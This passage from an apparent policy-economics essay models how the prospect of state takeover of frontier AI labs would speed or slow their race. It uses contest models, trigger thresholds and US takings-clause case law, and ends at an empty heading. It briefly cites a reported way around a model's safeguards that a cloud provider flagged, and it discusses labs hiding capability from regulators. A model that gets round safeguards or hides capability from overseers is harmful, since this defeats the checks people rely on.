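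The example also shows that a fall in share prices doesn't reveal whether an expected takeover makes firms race more or less. After paying for its effort, each firm expects a profit of 40 if it foresees no takeover. It expects 32.5 if the state would seize only the winner, and also 32.5 if the state would pay the winner in full and close the loser. Investors would mark the companies down by the same amount in both cases, though the firms race much less in the first and more in the second.

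A merger on equal terms would slow the firms most. If both sets of owners would receive the same share of a joint project, the gap after a takeover is zero, so the expected gap falls to 40 and effort to 10. Effort would halve even if owners received 60 each, the average value of the two positions without a takeover, so the terms need not be harsh. This works only if the state fixes equal shares in advance. If it instead based shares on each lab's strength at the time of the merger, the labs would race to be stronger by then.

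The effect of government equity stakes in every lab is harder to predict. A result in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) implies that if all prizes shrink by the same fraction and costs do not, effort shrinks by that fraction too. A certain levy of half of each firm's final gains would therefore cut effort from 20 to 10. But a state that took half the shares early would also bear half the cost of later research, because it would own half of the company paying for it. The original owners' gains and costs would both halve, and effort would stay at 20. A 50 percent public stake like the one Senator Sanders proposes could therefore take a great deal of money from owners without slowing their labs.

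### The same question in a model of frontier labs

The Tullock contest treats effort as money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the labs in more detail, with three labs choosing how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Faster research improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that destroys the value of every lab.

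In Gan's baseline, the leader ends up worth four times as much as each of the other labs, and the labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, a figure Gan assumes. When he halves the share of the industry's final value that depends on winning, research falls to 8.4 percent of computing power. Gan does not discuss takeovers, but his figures can be applied to them. If the labs expected an even chance that the state would seize the leader without payment and leave the others alone, the leader's position would be worth twice a loser's instead of four times, which is the case where Gan gets 8.4 percent.

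The delay is much smaller than the cut in research. Gan finds that the time from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field grows from 18 months to about 29. The delay is not longer because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each later stage.

In the opposite case, the leader would keep everything and each of the other labs would face a 60 percent chance of closure. By Gan's formula, the labs would then raise research to 95 percent of their computing power, the most the model allows.

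If the state would take the same fraction of every lab, whether or not it led, the labs in Gan's model would behave as before. Their owners would have less to gain from leading but also less to lose in a catastrophe, and the two effects cancel. In the Tullock contest, the same levy slows every lab because it shrinks the prize without reducing the cost of research. A general levy would therefore slow the race if labs are now restrained mainly by expense, but not if they are restrained mainly by fear of destroying their own companies.

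Gan's inputs are illustrative as well, and he leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way. In both models, the difference in payoff between first place and the rest drives effort, and fairly modest changes in that difference can have large effects.

### Competing to be the state's choice

Of the takeovers in the table, the one that makes the winner a contractor looks closest to current American policy and to the outcome The Cairo Review expects. The Pentagon also has long given secret work to private companies. Aschenbrenner compared AGI secrets to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, but *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that private companies make up much of the supply chain for both.

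A company may be worth less as a government contractor than as an independent company, because the state can bargain down its prices and limit its customers, and foreign buyers may leave. The Cairo Review warns that American intervention makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear that Washington could cut them off.

Firms that expect the state to choose a winner have to guess how it will choose. Corchón treats public contracts as contests in which firms spend money both to present their case and to influence the people who decide. If officials pick the most capable lab, the contest rewards the same research as before, and perhaps more of it. If officials pick the lab they trust most, the contest rewards lobbying, secure facilities and a willingness to accept military uses. Thierer predicts that labs would shift effort from research to politics, which fits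 the second case. According to the Cairo Review, the US government wants "best-in-class models" inside secure environments, on conditions it can shape. A lab that believed this would try both to build the most capable models and to show that it would accept the government's conditions.

Firms would spend less on the contest if the state had an obvious favorite than if its preferences were uncertain. In a version that Corchón describes, two firms are equally efficient but start with different chances of success, p and 1 − p, because the judges lean toward one of them. Each firm then spends p(1 − p) times the prize, which is a quarter of the prize when the chances are even. If everyone knows that officials favor one lab by 80 to 20, each spends 16 percent, because the favorite has little need to spend and the outsider has little hope of winning.

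The terms of the contract also affect how much firms spend. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe weapons competitions in which several companies build prototypes at their own expense and the government shares the cost with the winner only. Such a refund makes firms spend more, since they get part of the money back if they win. In the example, if the state also refunded half of the chosen contractor's research spending, effort per firm would rise from 17.5 to about 21.5, which is more than the 20 that firms spend when they expect no takeover. A state that planned to make the winner a contractor in order to slow the race could therefore speed it up with an ordinary procurement rule.

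### The fear of being shut out

Firms may race to avoid losing even when winning has become less attractive. In the table, a 50% chance of closure for the loser adds 2.5 to each firm's effort, whatever happens to the winner. A government could produce this effect by denying the loser chips or permission to train new models, without ordering it to close.

The draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) shows how strong the effect could be in a model where two teams race and the loser receives a fixed fraction of what the winner can consume. The leader must push AI far enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the other team. When the leader's head start is small, cutting the loser's fraction from 80 to 70 percent roughly doubles how far the leader pushes, from about 65 units of AI use to about 140. In the same example, the best level for society is 40 units. Currie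 chose the inputs to explore the model, so only the direction and steepness of the effect carry over to real races.

Firms can race to build AGI even when they would prefer that nobody built it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a crowded industry, the threat of a takeover that would make winning unprofitable may therefore not stop any firm from racing.

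*The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) recounts a Pentagon dinner in the fall of 1993, still known in the defense industry as "the Last Supper". William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, warned about two dozen defense executives that shrinking budgets could not support all their companies, and a wave of mergers followed. Those companies combined because demand was falling, but AI labs that expect a growing budget and a role for only one lab may be less willing to share that role.

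A takeover could also help firms that lose the race. Schneier and Sanders favor nationalizing labs that investors reject, and they point to weak technology shares and doubts about whether the labs will ever make a lasting profit. Suppose a losing lab's position is worth 20 without a rescue, and the state would buy the lab for 40. An even chance of rescue would raise the value of losing to 30, which would reduce the gap between winning and losing to 70 and effort to 17.5. However, a state that waits for the market to reject a lab would probably pay little for it.

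### Growing too large or too useful to seize

This section has so far treated the chance of a takeover as independent of what firms do, but a lab might try to reduce it. The Cairo Review notes that the leading labs are tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals, business software and consumer products. Each tie makes a seizure more disruptive and adds people who would oppose it. A firm that believes size will protect it from a takeover has a reason to grow that is separate from beating its rivals.

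In the contest model's earlier case, the state would seize the winner and pay 40, so a seizure costs the owners 60. Suppose each extra unit a firm spends lowers the chance of seizure by one percentage point if that firm wins. Evenly matched firms each win half the time, so the unit brings an expected gain of 0.5 × 60 × 0.01 = 0.3 and needs to earn back only 0.7 through better odds of winning. If the firms still end up facing an even chance of seizure, each spends about 17.9 instead of 12.5, which undoes most of the slowing that the takeover would have caused. If spending instead raised the risk by the same amount, as it would if a level of capability triggered the takeover, each firm would spend only about 9.6.

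Whether growth makes a takeover more or less likely probably depends on the kind of growth. A lab with hundreds of millions of users is hard to seize without disrupting their work and angering them. But if the military relies on a lab's models, that dependence could itself trigger a takeover. Being useful to the military may protect the owners' shares but cause them to lose control of the lab.

Size also makes the labs dependent on the government. They need its help with chips, electricity, building permits and foreign markets, so officials can put pressure on them without seizing anything. Suppliers are another point of pressure, because a lab that runs on another company's computers may be easy to stop even if it is hard to nationalize. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud division alerted officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, shortly before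 the government restricted the model.

### Where the model could mislead

Real labs differ, and a takeover would threaten some more than others. In Corchón's treatment of unequal contests, firms with more to gain or lower costs spend more, and weak ones may give up. Suppose three firms are equally efficient and two of them face a gap of 80. The third stops competing if its own gap is 40 or less, as might happen if it were sure that officials would never choose it. The other two then spend 20 each, compared with 17.8 each if all three faced a gap of 80.

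Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, find that when contestants differ in ability, widening the gap between prizes can encourage or deter effort, depending on how common efficient contestants are relative to inefficient ones. They also find that a winner-takes-all prize produces the most effort when costs rise in proportion to effort or more slowly. AI labs' costs may rise faster than their effort, since chips, power and skilled researchers become more expensive as everyone tries to buy more.

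The example also assumes that the firms agree about what the state will do. Expectations of a takeover must be widely shared to slow an industry much. If only one firm expects the state to seize the winner, that firm faces a gap of 50 and its rival a gap of 80. The first firm then spends about 11.8 and its rival about 18.9, only slightly less than the 20 the rival would spend if neither expected a takeover. Gan reaches a similar result for a lab that holds back for any reason. When one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power.

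Firms may also misjudge their own strength. According to *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025), overconfidence lowers effort when contestants think they are likely to win and raises it when there are so many rivals that even an overconfident firm expects to lose. If each of five equal firms believes its own effort counts double, each spends 22 percent of the gap in value between winning and losing instead of 16 percent, and together they spend more than the whole gap. A lab that is too sure the state will choose it could therefore spend too little or too much.

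The people who decide how much a firm spends on research don't always pay for it themselves. Chowdhury and Sheremeta analyze a case in which entrepreneurs borrow their research money and go bankrupt if they lose. Because the lenders bear the loser's debts, each firm spends a third of the prize, rather than the quarter it would spend if it bore its own losses. Labs that spend their investors' money may behave somewhat like this. If so, the prospect of closure would restrain them less than it restrains their investors.

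Finally, the model includes only money, while some founders want AGI for the influence it would bring. Such a founder would lose a lot in a takeover even if the state paid the company's full market value, so the case in which the state "pays the winner in full" may not apply to the people who set the pace of development.

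## Does it matter when the takeover comes and what sets it off?

The Tullock contest leaves out timing. In a real race, a takeover could come while every lab is still working or years after one has won, and a lab that sees it coming has time to adjust. Once timing is included, the same threat can speed a firm up or slow it down, depending on whether the state would take what the firm has already won and whether the firm's own progress sets off the takeover.

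### A takeover that could come any day

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race in which firms pay for research every year until one of them succeeds. Their model contains no government, but it is easy to add one. Suppose a firm spends x a year and succeeds at a rate of √x a year, so it must quadruple its spending to double its speed. A rival succeeds at rate a, the interest rate is r, and the government takes over at rate s. (A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance in any year.) The winner receives V. A firm that is still racing when the rival succeeds or the state steps in receives nothing. Its expected profit is

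(√x·V − x)/(r + s + a + √x)

The numerator is the firm's expected winnings from a year of racing, minus its spending. The denominator adds up everything that makes later years of racing count for less: interest, a takeover, the rival's success and the firm's own success. The calculation is like valuing a permanent income by dividing the yearly amount by the interest rate. Lee and Wilde also include a fixed cost of entry, which does not change how much a firm spends once it has joined.

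Write b for r + s + a. Profit is highest where x + 2b√x = Vb, which gives

√x = −b + √(b² + Vb)

In the table, r is 0.1 and V is 10, the value of an income of 1 a year forever at that interest rate. In the third column, the rival's rate is fixed at 0.1. In the last column, an identical rival also chooses its own spending.

| What the firm expects | Value of winning | Spending, rival fixed | Spending, equal rival responds |
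|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 10 | 1.51 | 11.3 |
| Takeover at rate 0.2, past winnings safe | 10 | 2.69 | 11.7 |
| Takeover at rate 0.2, past winnings seized too | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

With the rival's rate fixed, the same yearly risk raises spending by nearly 80 percent if a takeover spares the winner, and cuts it by more than half if it does not. The firm adds speed until the marginal cost equals the gain from success, which is V minus the value of still being in the race. Without takeover risk, being in the race is worth 7.54, so success adds 2.46. A takeover that spares winners lowers the value of being in the race to 6.72, so success adds 3.28. If the state can also seize past winnings, the winner's income of 1 a year is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or 3.33, and success adds 1.64.

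In the formula, s appears only in the sum a + s, so a takeover that spares winners affects the firm exactly as a faster rival would. Lee and Wilde found that firms spend more when their rivals are faster.

When the rival also responds, most of the acceleration disappears. Spending rises by only about 4 percent, because two equal firms already push each other so hard that the prospect of a takeover adds little urgency. The slowdown, however, becomes larger. On these numbers, a takeover that might come at any time gives evenly matched labs little reason to hurry, but a strong reason to slow down if they could not keep what they won.

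A ban on new private training that left existing models on sale would be close to the case where past winnings are safe. Nationalizing a working AGI would be the case where the state seizes them. Seizure with partial compensation falls between the two. If the rival's rate is fixed and firms that have not yet won get no payment, the threat of takeover leaves a firm's spending unchanged when the state pays about 43 percent of the value of the winnings it seizes. The firm speeds up if compensation is higher and slows down if it is lower.

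How firms pay for research also matters. In Glenn Loury's earlier version of the model, which Lee and Wilde revised, firms pay all their research costs at the start, and each firm spends less when it has more rivals. In that version, takeover risk slightly slows evenly matched firms even when winners are safe from takeover. Labs are somewhere in between, since they pay salaries monthly but reserve computing power years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

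### A known date

Unlike a constant yearly risk, a fixed takeover date gets closer. If everyone knows the date, and the state will leave alone whatever firms have won by then, the firm in the example spends more as it approaches. With the rival's rate again fixed at 0.1, the firm spends at a yearly rate of about 1.8 two years before the date, 2.8 one year before and 5.4 six months before. The rate approaches 25 on the last day, when only immediate success has any value.

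If the state will also take past winnings on the takeover date, the firm gradually reduces its spending instead. With a year left, winning brings at most a year's income, worth about 0.95, and the firm spends less than 0.23 a year. A government that announced a date and promised to respect earlier successes would therefore cause the worst rush, though it might make that promise to be fair.

The rush is also limited because a nearer takeover would keep some firms from entering the race. In the first case, entering is worth 6.6 with a year to go and 5.3 with six months to go, so a firm with a fixed cost of 6 would enter with a year left but not with six months left. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) models a patent race with a deadline and finds that the optimal deadline is shorter when firms work faster. Nobody has an exact date for an AI takeover by the government. Aschenbrenner's forecast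 gives a window of about two years, and a lab that half believes it would presumably show only a weaker version of either pattern.

### A crisis

The risk of a foreign breakthrough or a war over Taiwan works like the constant rate s, because no lab can change it. Security incidents don't fit a constant rate, because a lab may cause an accident by rushing. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) counts such incidents among the things that determine when a state takes control.

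Suppose only the firm's own accidents can trigger a takeover, and each unit of speed adds half as much to the takeover risk as to the chance of success. If past winnings are safe and the rival's rate is fixed, the firm cuts its spending from 1.51 to 1.06 and faces a takeover rate of about 0.51 a year. If the same rate came from events abroad, the firm would spend 4.2, about four times as much.

When an accident at any lab could lead the government to take over all of them, the result lies between these cases. Each lab can reduce only its own part of the risk, and the rest is as far outside its control as a foreign crisis. The labs in Gan's model have the same problem with their shared risk of catastrophe. They pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend it to 69 months. One lab following the rule alone achieves much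 less. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so applying the result to a government takeover is an inference.

### A line the firms cross themselves

Now suppose a known level of capability triggers the takeover, and two firms can each stay below that level or cross it. The numbers, again illustrative, are one firm's expected payoffs.

| The firm's choice | Rival stays below | Rival crosses |
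|---|---|---|
| Stay below | 100 | 20 |
| Cross, no takeover expected | 300 | 160 |
| Cross, takeover expected | 64 | 42 |

The state is expected to seize only the firm that crosses first. An 80 percent chance of seizure with compensation of 5 would reduce that firm's expected payoff from 300 to 64. If both firms cross, each has an even chance of getting 64 for being first or 20 for being second, so each expects 42 on average.

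Without a takeover, each firm does better by crossing, whatever its rival does. When firms expect a takeover, each does better by staying below if its rival stays below (100 against 64) and by crossing if its rival crosses (42 against 20). Both outcomes are stable, but both firms prefer mutual restraint. The expected takeover therefore turns the race into a coordination problem, in which each firm's choice depends on what it thinks the other will do. In this example, a firm does better by holding back if it is more than about 38 percent sure that its rival will too.

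The threat has to be strong to achieve this. If compensation stays at 5 and the chance of seizure is below about 68 percent, crossing is the better choice in every case. Between 68 and 95 percent, both outcomes are possible. Above 95 percent, each firm prefers to stay below even if its rival crosses. A modest increase in the expected chance of takeover could therefore change nothing, or it could make restraint possible.

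Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three regions in a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, holding back is stable but constant racing is not. In the middle range either can happen, and the firms can sustain restraint by keeping pace with safety research and threatening to race forever if either departs from that pace. The same reasoning would apply if the disaster were a takeover of the whole industry.

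Firms hold back in these models because they already have profitable businesses to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies races in which the winner gets nearly everything and later arrivals get almost nothing. In those races, a loss that hits every firm deters none of them, because each firm would suffer it whether or not it moved first. A threat to seize the whole industry would restrain a lab with large current sales more than a startup that is worth something only if it wins.

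The runner-up's value after a seizure also matters. If it were more than 64 instead of 20, neither firm would want to be first, and each would stay below even if it expected the other to cross. Here too, shutting out the losers would weaken restraint.

### When firms disagree about the odds

One skeptical firm can undo the restraint. Suppose one firm puts the chance of seizure at 50 percent and the other at 80. The skeptic values crossing alone at 152.5, compared with 100 if both hold back, so it crosses. The other firm expects this and crosses too, because crossing is then worth 42 to it and holding back only 20, even though its own estimate of seizure hasn't changed. The firms in the table hold back only if each expects a takeover and believes its rival does too.

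In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar problem, in which a firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops racing. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or never. Faster news about a rival's decision can do harm for a while, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

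Executives have said that their willingness to slow down depends on their competitors, though they were talking about the dangers of AI rather than a government takeover. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, commits the company to slowing down only if the whole industry does.

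Disagreement also matters when the takeover could come at any time. Two firms may expect it at the same rate but disagree about whether the state would let them keep what they had already won. In the first example, that difference alone changes spending from 2.69 to 0.68.

### Stopping just short, if anyone knows where the line is

If the labs know what threshold would trigger a takeover and trust each other not to cross it, they have reason to advance until they are just below it. They could then keep competing by making models cheaper, faster or better at particular jobs, so the race would change direction more than it stopped. It might also become unstable, because several labs just below the threshold could each cross it quickly, and a rumor that one had started might be enough to make the others follow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verification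 of AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stretch less stable.

In experiments on climate cooperation, groups of players pay to keep emissions below a level that would bring losses for everyone. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes studies finding that groups coordinate well when they know this threshold, and that cooperation collapses when they don't, though players still do better than with no threshold at all. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* cites Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation that if nobody knows where the threshold is, the coordination game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by contributing less, whatever the others do. Similarly, a lab that doesn't know what would trigger a government takeover may reason that one more training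 run probably won't do it.

Most people don't know where the American threshold is. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government may classify the tests that determine which models fall under its unpublished August testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. The framework is voluntary, but it is the closest thing to a capability trigger now in use. A handful of leading companies attended the briefing, where, according to Nolan's source, nobody clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

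Publishing an exact line also has a drawback. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and some warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it matches the danger behind it. A lab could then stay below the official line while passing the level of danger that concerns officials.

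### Hiding capability

A capability trigger works only if officials can see the capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if officials lack visibility into AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before they knew it existed. A lab that expects the government to take over once it reaches the threshold therefore has a reason to hide that it has reached it. It could keep its best model for its own researchers, avoid public tests, or release a weaker version.

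The August framework may add to this incentive. Companies hand over models nearly ready for launch for up to 30 days, during which their own employees may have only limited access. A lab that never launches its strongest model avoids the review and keeps using the model. An order that disrupts a release can have the same effect. After the June order against Anthropic, Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reported a cloud-computing analyst's view that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model.

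Secrecy would be poor evidence that a lab fears a takeover, because labs have other reasons for it. Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced research abilities for internal use. The most common reasons they gave were keeping an advantage over competitors (12 interviews) and saving scarce computing power for research (10). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also argues that the wish to reach AGI first and the wish to hold back outside releases reinforce each other. The interviewed researchers mostly meant withholding models from the public, which a lab could do while telling the government everything.

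Hiding a model from the state is riskier. In seven of the interviews, researchers expected the government to stop labs from keeping such systems to themselves, and one predicted an FBI raid. If the government discovered the model, it could respond with the seizure the lab had hoped to avoid, on worse terms.

Concealment also weakens restraint between firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which firms can hide the models they build, so one firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. When risk is in the middle range, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough. In Gan's model, by contrast, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A takeover threat that leads firms to hide their research could therefore remove the trust required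 for that threat to slow the race.

### Cashing out early

A firm can also respond by trying to earn income sooner. Suppose a project costs 10 today and would pay 20 in three years. At an interest rate of 0.1, that payment is worth 14.8 now, so the firm goes ahead. If there is also a takeover rate of 0.2, with no compensation, the payment is worth only 8.1, so the firm drops the project and puts the money into something that pays this year. Owners of oil fields face a similar choice between pumping faster and drilling new wells.

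A lab could cash out by releasing models sooner, charging more for them, or moving computing power from research to customers. All three raise current income, but moving computing power to customers slows work on AGI, while an early release may speed it up by bringing in money and users. An early release may also put pressure on rivals to release. If two labs fear a takeover, the one that expects the state to react to what it sees could hide its progress, while the one that expects a takeover regardless could release early.

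Owners who fear a takeover can sell their shares without changing the lab's work. Selling protects them only if the buyers are less worried than they are, since a buyer who expects the same takeover will pay less. Such sales would gradually move ownership toward the people who least expect the state to step in. If those people also choose the managers, the industry's plans could reflect less fear of a takeover than its founders and early investors felt.

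## What would the owners be paid?

In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". That standard largely determines the compensation rate. It leaves out much of what a lab's owners hope to gain, and a state can take control in several ways without paying at all.

Company shares are plainly property. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking half the stock of the major AI companies would require payment, even though Senator Sanders calls it a one-time tax. In *Loretto*, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building owner give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. If calling a seizure a tax were enough to avoid compensation, the state could seize a house and call it a tax payable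 in land. A special tax on the labs' profits would be different, because governments don't owe compensation for ordinary taxes, even heavy ones.

The legal status of model weights, a lab's most valuable asset, is less settled. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, which a mathematical training process lacks, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas. Labs therefore protect their weights and methods mostly as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause, but courts have rarely applied that ruling.

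### Who can order a seizure?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he could not do this without authority from Congress. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it. A president who seized a frontier AI lab without authority from Congress would face the same objection.

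The Defense Production Act let the president requisition property when Truman acted, but he had not met its conditions for doing so. Congress let that part of the act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, in return for fair payment. That law covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and nobody has tested whether a language model is either.

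The remaining powers of the DPA direct companies without seizing them. Rozenshtein separates three demands that the Pentagon could have made of Anthropic in their dispute of February 2026:

- Priority access to the product that other customers already buy. The government uses this power regularly, and its legality is not in doubt.
- The same model without the company's contractual limits on use. The government could argue that the weights are identical and only the terms differ. Anthropic could reply that it offers no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language on allocating services slightly favors the government.
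- A retrained model with its safety restrictions removed. This looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let officials order one. By default, federal rules allow a company to reject orders for things it doesn't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

In all three cases the company makes a sale, so the owners would lose control over decisions more than they would lose revenue. The rules let the company refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular payment terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

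Hastings-Woodhouse raises the possibility that a president could divert chips to a state project. The president would first have to find that the chips are scarce, essential to defense and not obtainable otherwise without serious disruption to the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That finding would not be difficult to make about advanced chips. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would also limit these powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

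The act is also temporary. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and a stopgap budget extends it only to December 11, 2026 (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, 2026).

### Patents, secrecy orders and the atomic precedent

Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the government and its contractors may use any patented invention without permission. The owner cannot stop them, but can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation", which usually means a royalty. A national AI project could therefore use every lab's patents from its first day and pay later. The section does not cover trade secrets, so it would apply to only a small part of what the labs know.

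Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can issue a secrecy order when a defense agency considers publishing an invention dangerous. The order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Each order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and several thousand are in force. An inventor can claim compensation for the damage, but has to show what the invention would have earned, which is hard when it has never been on the market. A lab can avoid these orders by not applying for patents, which gives it another reason to keep its methods secret.

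The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went furthest, making a new federal commission the owner of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The act ended private patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones in return for just compensation. People who later made such inventions could apply for an award. When setting payments, the commission had to consider how useful and novel the invention was and how much of the research the government had funded. It could also consider what the work had cost. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues eventually received about $300,000 for their patent on slowing neutrons, a process central to the nuclear reactor.

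A similar law for AGI would pay owners by a formula that Congress wrote, which might give them little for the profits they expected. If it passed before anyone had built AGI, the owners would also have a weaker claim, because there would be no working system to pay for. The precedent is limited, though, because the government had funded most of the bomb and few private fortunes depended on it in 1946, whereas investors have funded the frontier labs.

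Merging the labs would raise a further problem because each would have to show the others its secrets. In *Monsanto*, a federal agency wanted to use one pesticide maker's confidential data to approve its competitors' products. The Court required compensation for the period in which the law had promised secrecy. Musser suggests that regulators could avoid such claims by not promising secrecy when they license a model, though some scholars think courts would reject this. A lab that discloses its methods to officials for testing today may therefore be giving up part of its claim to compensation in a later merger, depending on what the officials promise about secrecy.

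### What a court would count

Compensation is usually market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court limited that measure in a way that matters a great deal to AI labs. Cors bought a worn-out tugboat from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 repairing it. The government requisitioned it that October and offered him $9,000. A lower court valued it at $15,500, of which $5,000 came from the wartime boom in shipping and the government's own demand for vessels.

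The Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that the government need not pay for "hold-up value", the Court's term for any increase in value created by the government's own special demand. The government also need not pay for an increase caused by the prospect of a taking. Owners still keep the benefit of their own improvements and of a general rise in prices. Four of the nine justices dissented, as Muir recorded in a case note.

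Under this rule, a lab's owners would be paid for the value created by millions of private customers wanting its model. They probably wouldn't be paid for whatever investors had added because armies and spy agencies badly wanted the same model. If AGI determines military power, as Aschenbrenner expects, the excluded part could be most of the lab's value. Separating private from government demand would be very hard, and the Supreme Court complained that the lower court had not done so when valuing a tugboat.

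Two weeks after *Cors*, in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court considered the taking of a whole business. The Army had taken over a family laundry in Omaha from November 1942 to March 1946, keeping most of its 180 workers and one of the owners as manager. The laundry lost its regular customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and about $46,000 for damage to the machinery, but nothing for the lost customers. The Court ruled that the government also owed whatever a buyer would have paid for temporary use of the customer base.

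The Court's test for compensation was whether the value could pass from one owner to another. The state does not pay for the special value a property has to a particular owner. The Court treated that loss as "part of the burden of common citizenship". The state also does not pay for what the taker gains. Founders would therefore get nothing for their lost influence over AGI, so their compensation rate would be lower than their investors'.

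Under *Kimball Laundry*, the state also owes nothing for lost customers when it takes only a business's land and buildings and leaves the owner free to move. If it took a lab's data centers but not the company, it would owe the price of the buildings and machines. It would owe nothing for the months the lab lost while looking for new computing power, even if the lab fell behind its rivals in that time.

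A state might also occupy a lab for the length of a crisis. In 1943 the U.S. government ran the Pewee coal mine for five months to avert a national strike, and the mine lost about $36,000 in that time. The owners sued for the full loss and received $2,241. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951). It confirmed that the seizure was a taking even though the company kept its title to the mine. It also confirmed that the normal payment for temporary possession is the reasonable value of the property's use. The Court reasoned that the government had become the proprietor by taking operating control, so it was entitled to the profits and responsible for the losses.

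Rent fairly compensates the owner of a mine or a laundry for a temporary seizure. A frontier lab would lose more, because its models can fall behind within months and its researchers may leave. Some of that loss might count as damage that a normal tenant would pay for, but no court has had to calculate the value of such a loss.

### A share price that already includes the threat

For a listed company, a court would probably start from the share price. But investors know the government might seize the company, so the price already reflects the compensation they expect, and that compensation depends on the price.

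Let V be the value of a company that nobody can seize, P its market value and q the probability of seizure. If the state will pay the full market price, then

P = (1 − q)V + qP

This gives P = V for any q below 1. The threat of seizure does not affect the share price, because investors expect to get that price either way. If seizure is certain, every P satisfies the equation, so it does not determine the price.

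Now suppose investors expect only a fraction d of the market price, perhaps because of *Cors* or years of litigation. Then P = (1 − q)V/(1 − qd). With V at 100 and d at 0.8, the results are:

| Chance of seizure | Market value | Payment if the state seizes the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 78 |
| 50% | 83 | 67 |
| 90% | 36 | 29 |

A rule that appears to pay owners 80 percent of their company's value would pay only 29 percent of its original value once investors are nearly sure of a seizure. A government could therefore pay less by talking about nationalization for a year before doing it.

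In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that it would be unjust for the government to lower a property's value by threatening to take it and then profit from the lower price. Courts should therefore ignore any fall or rise in value caused by the prospect of a taking. Appraisers normally do this by looking at similar property that the government isn't expected to take. But every American frontier lab faces much the same threat, so there may be no unaffected company to use for comparison. Courts would then have to rely on revenue forecasts, and the two sides' experts would differ by hundreds of billions of dollars.

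### Taking only the votes

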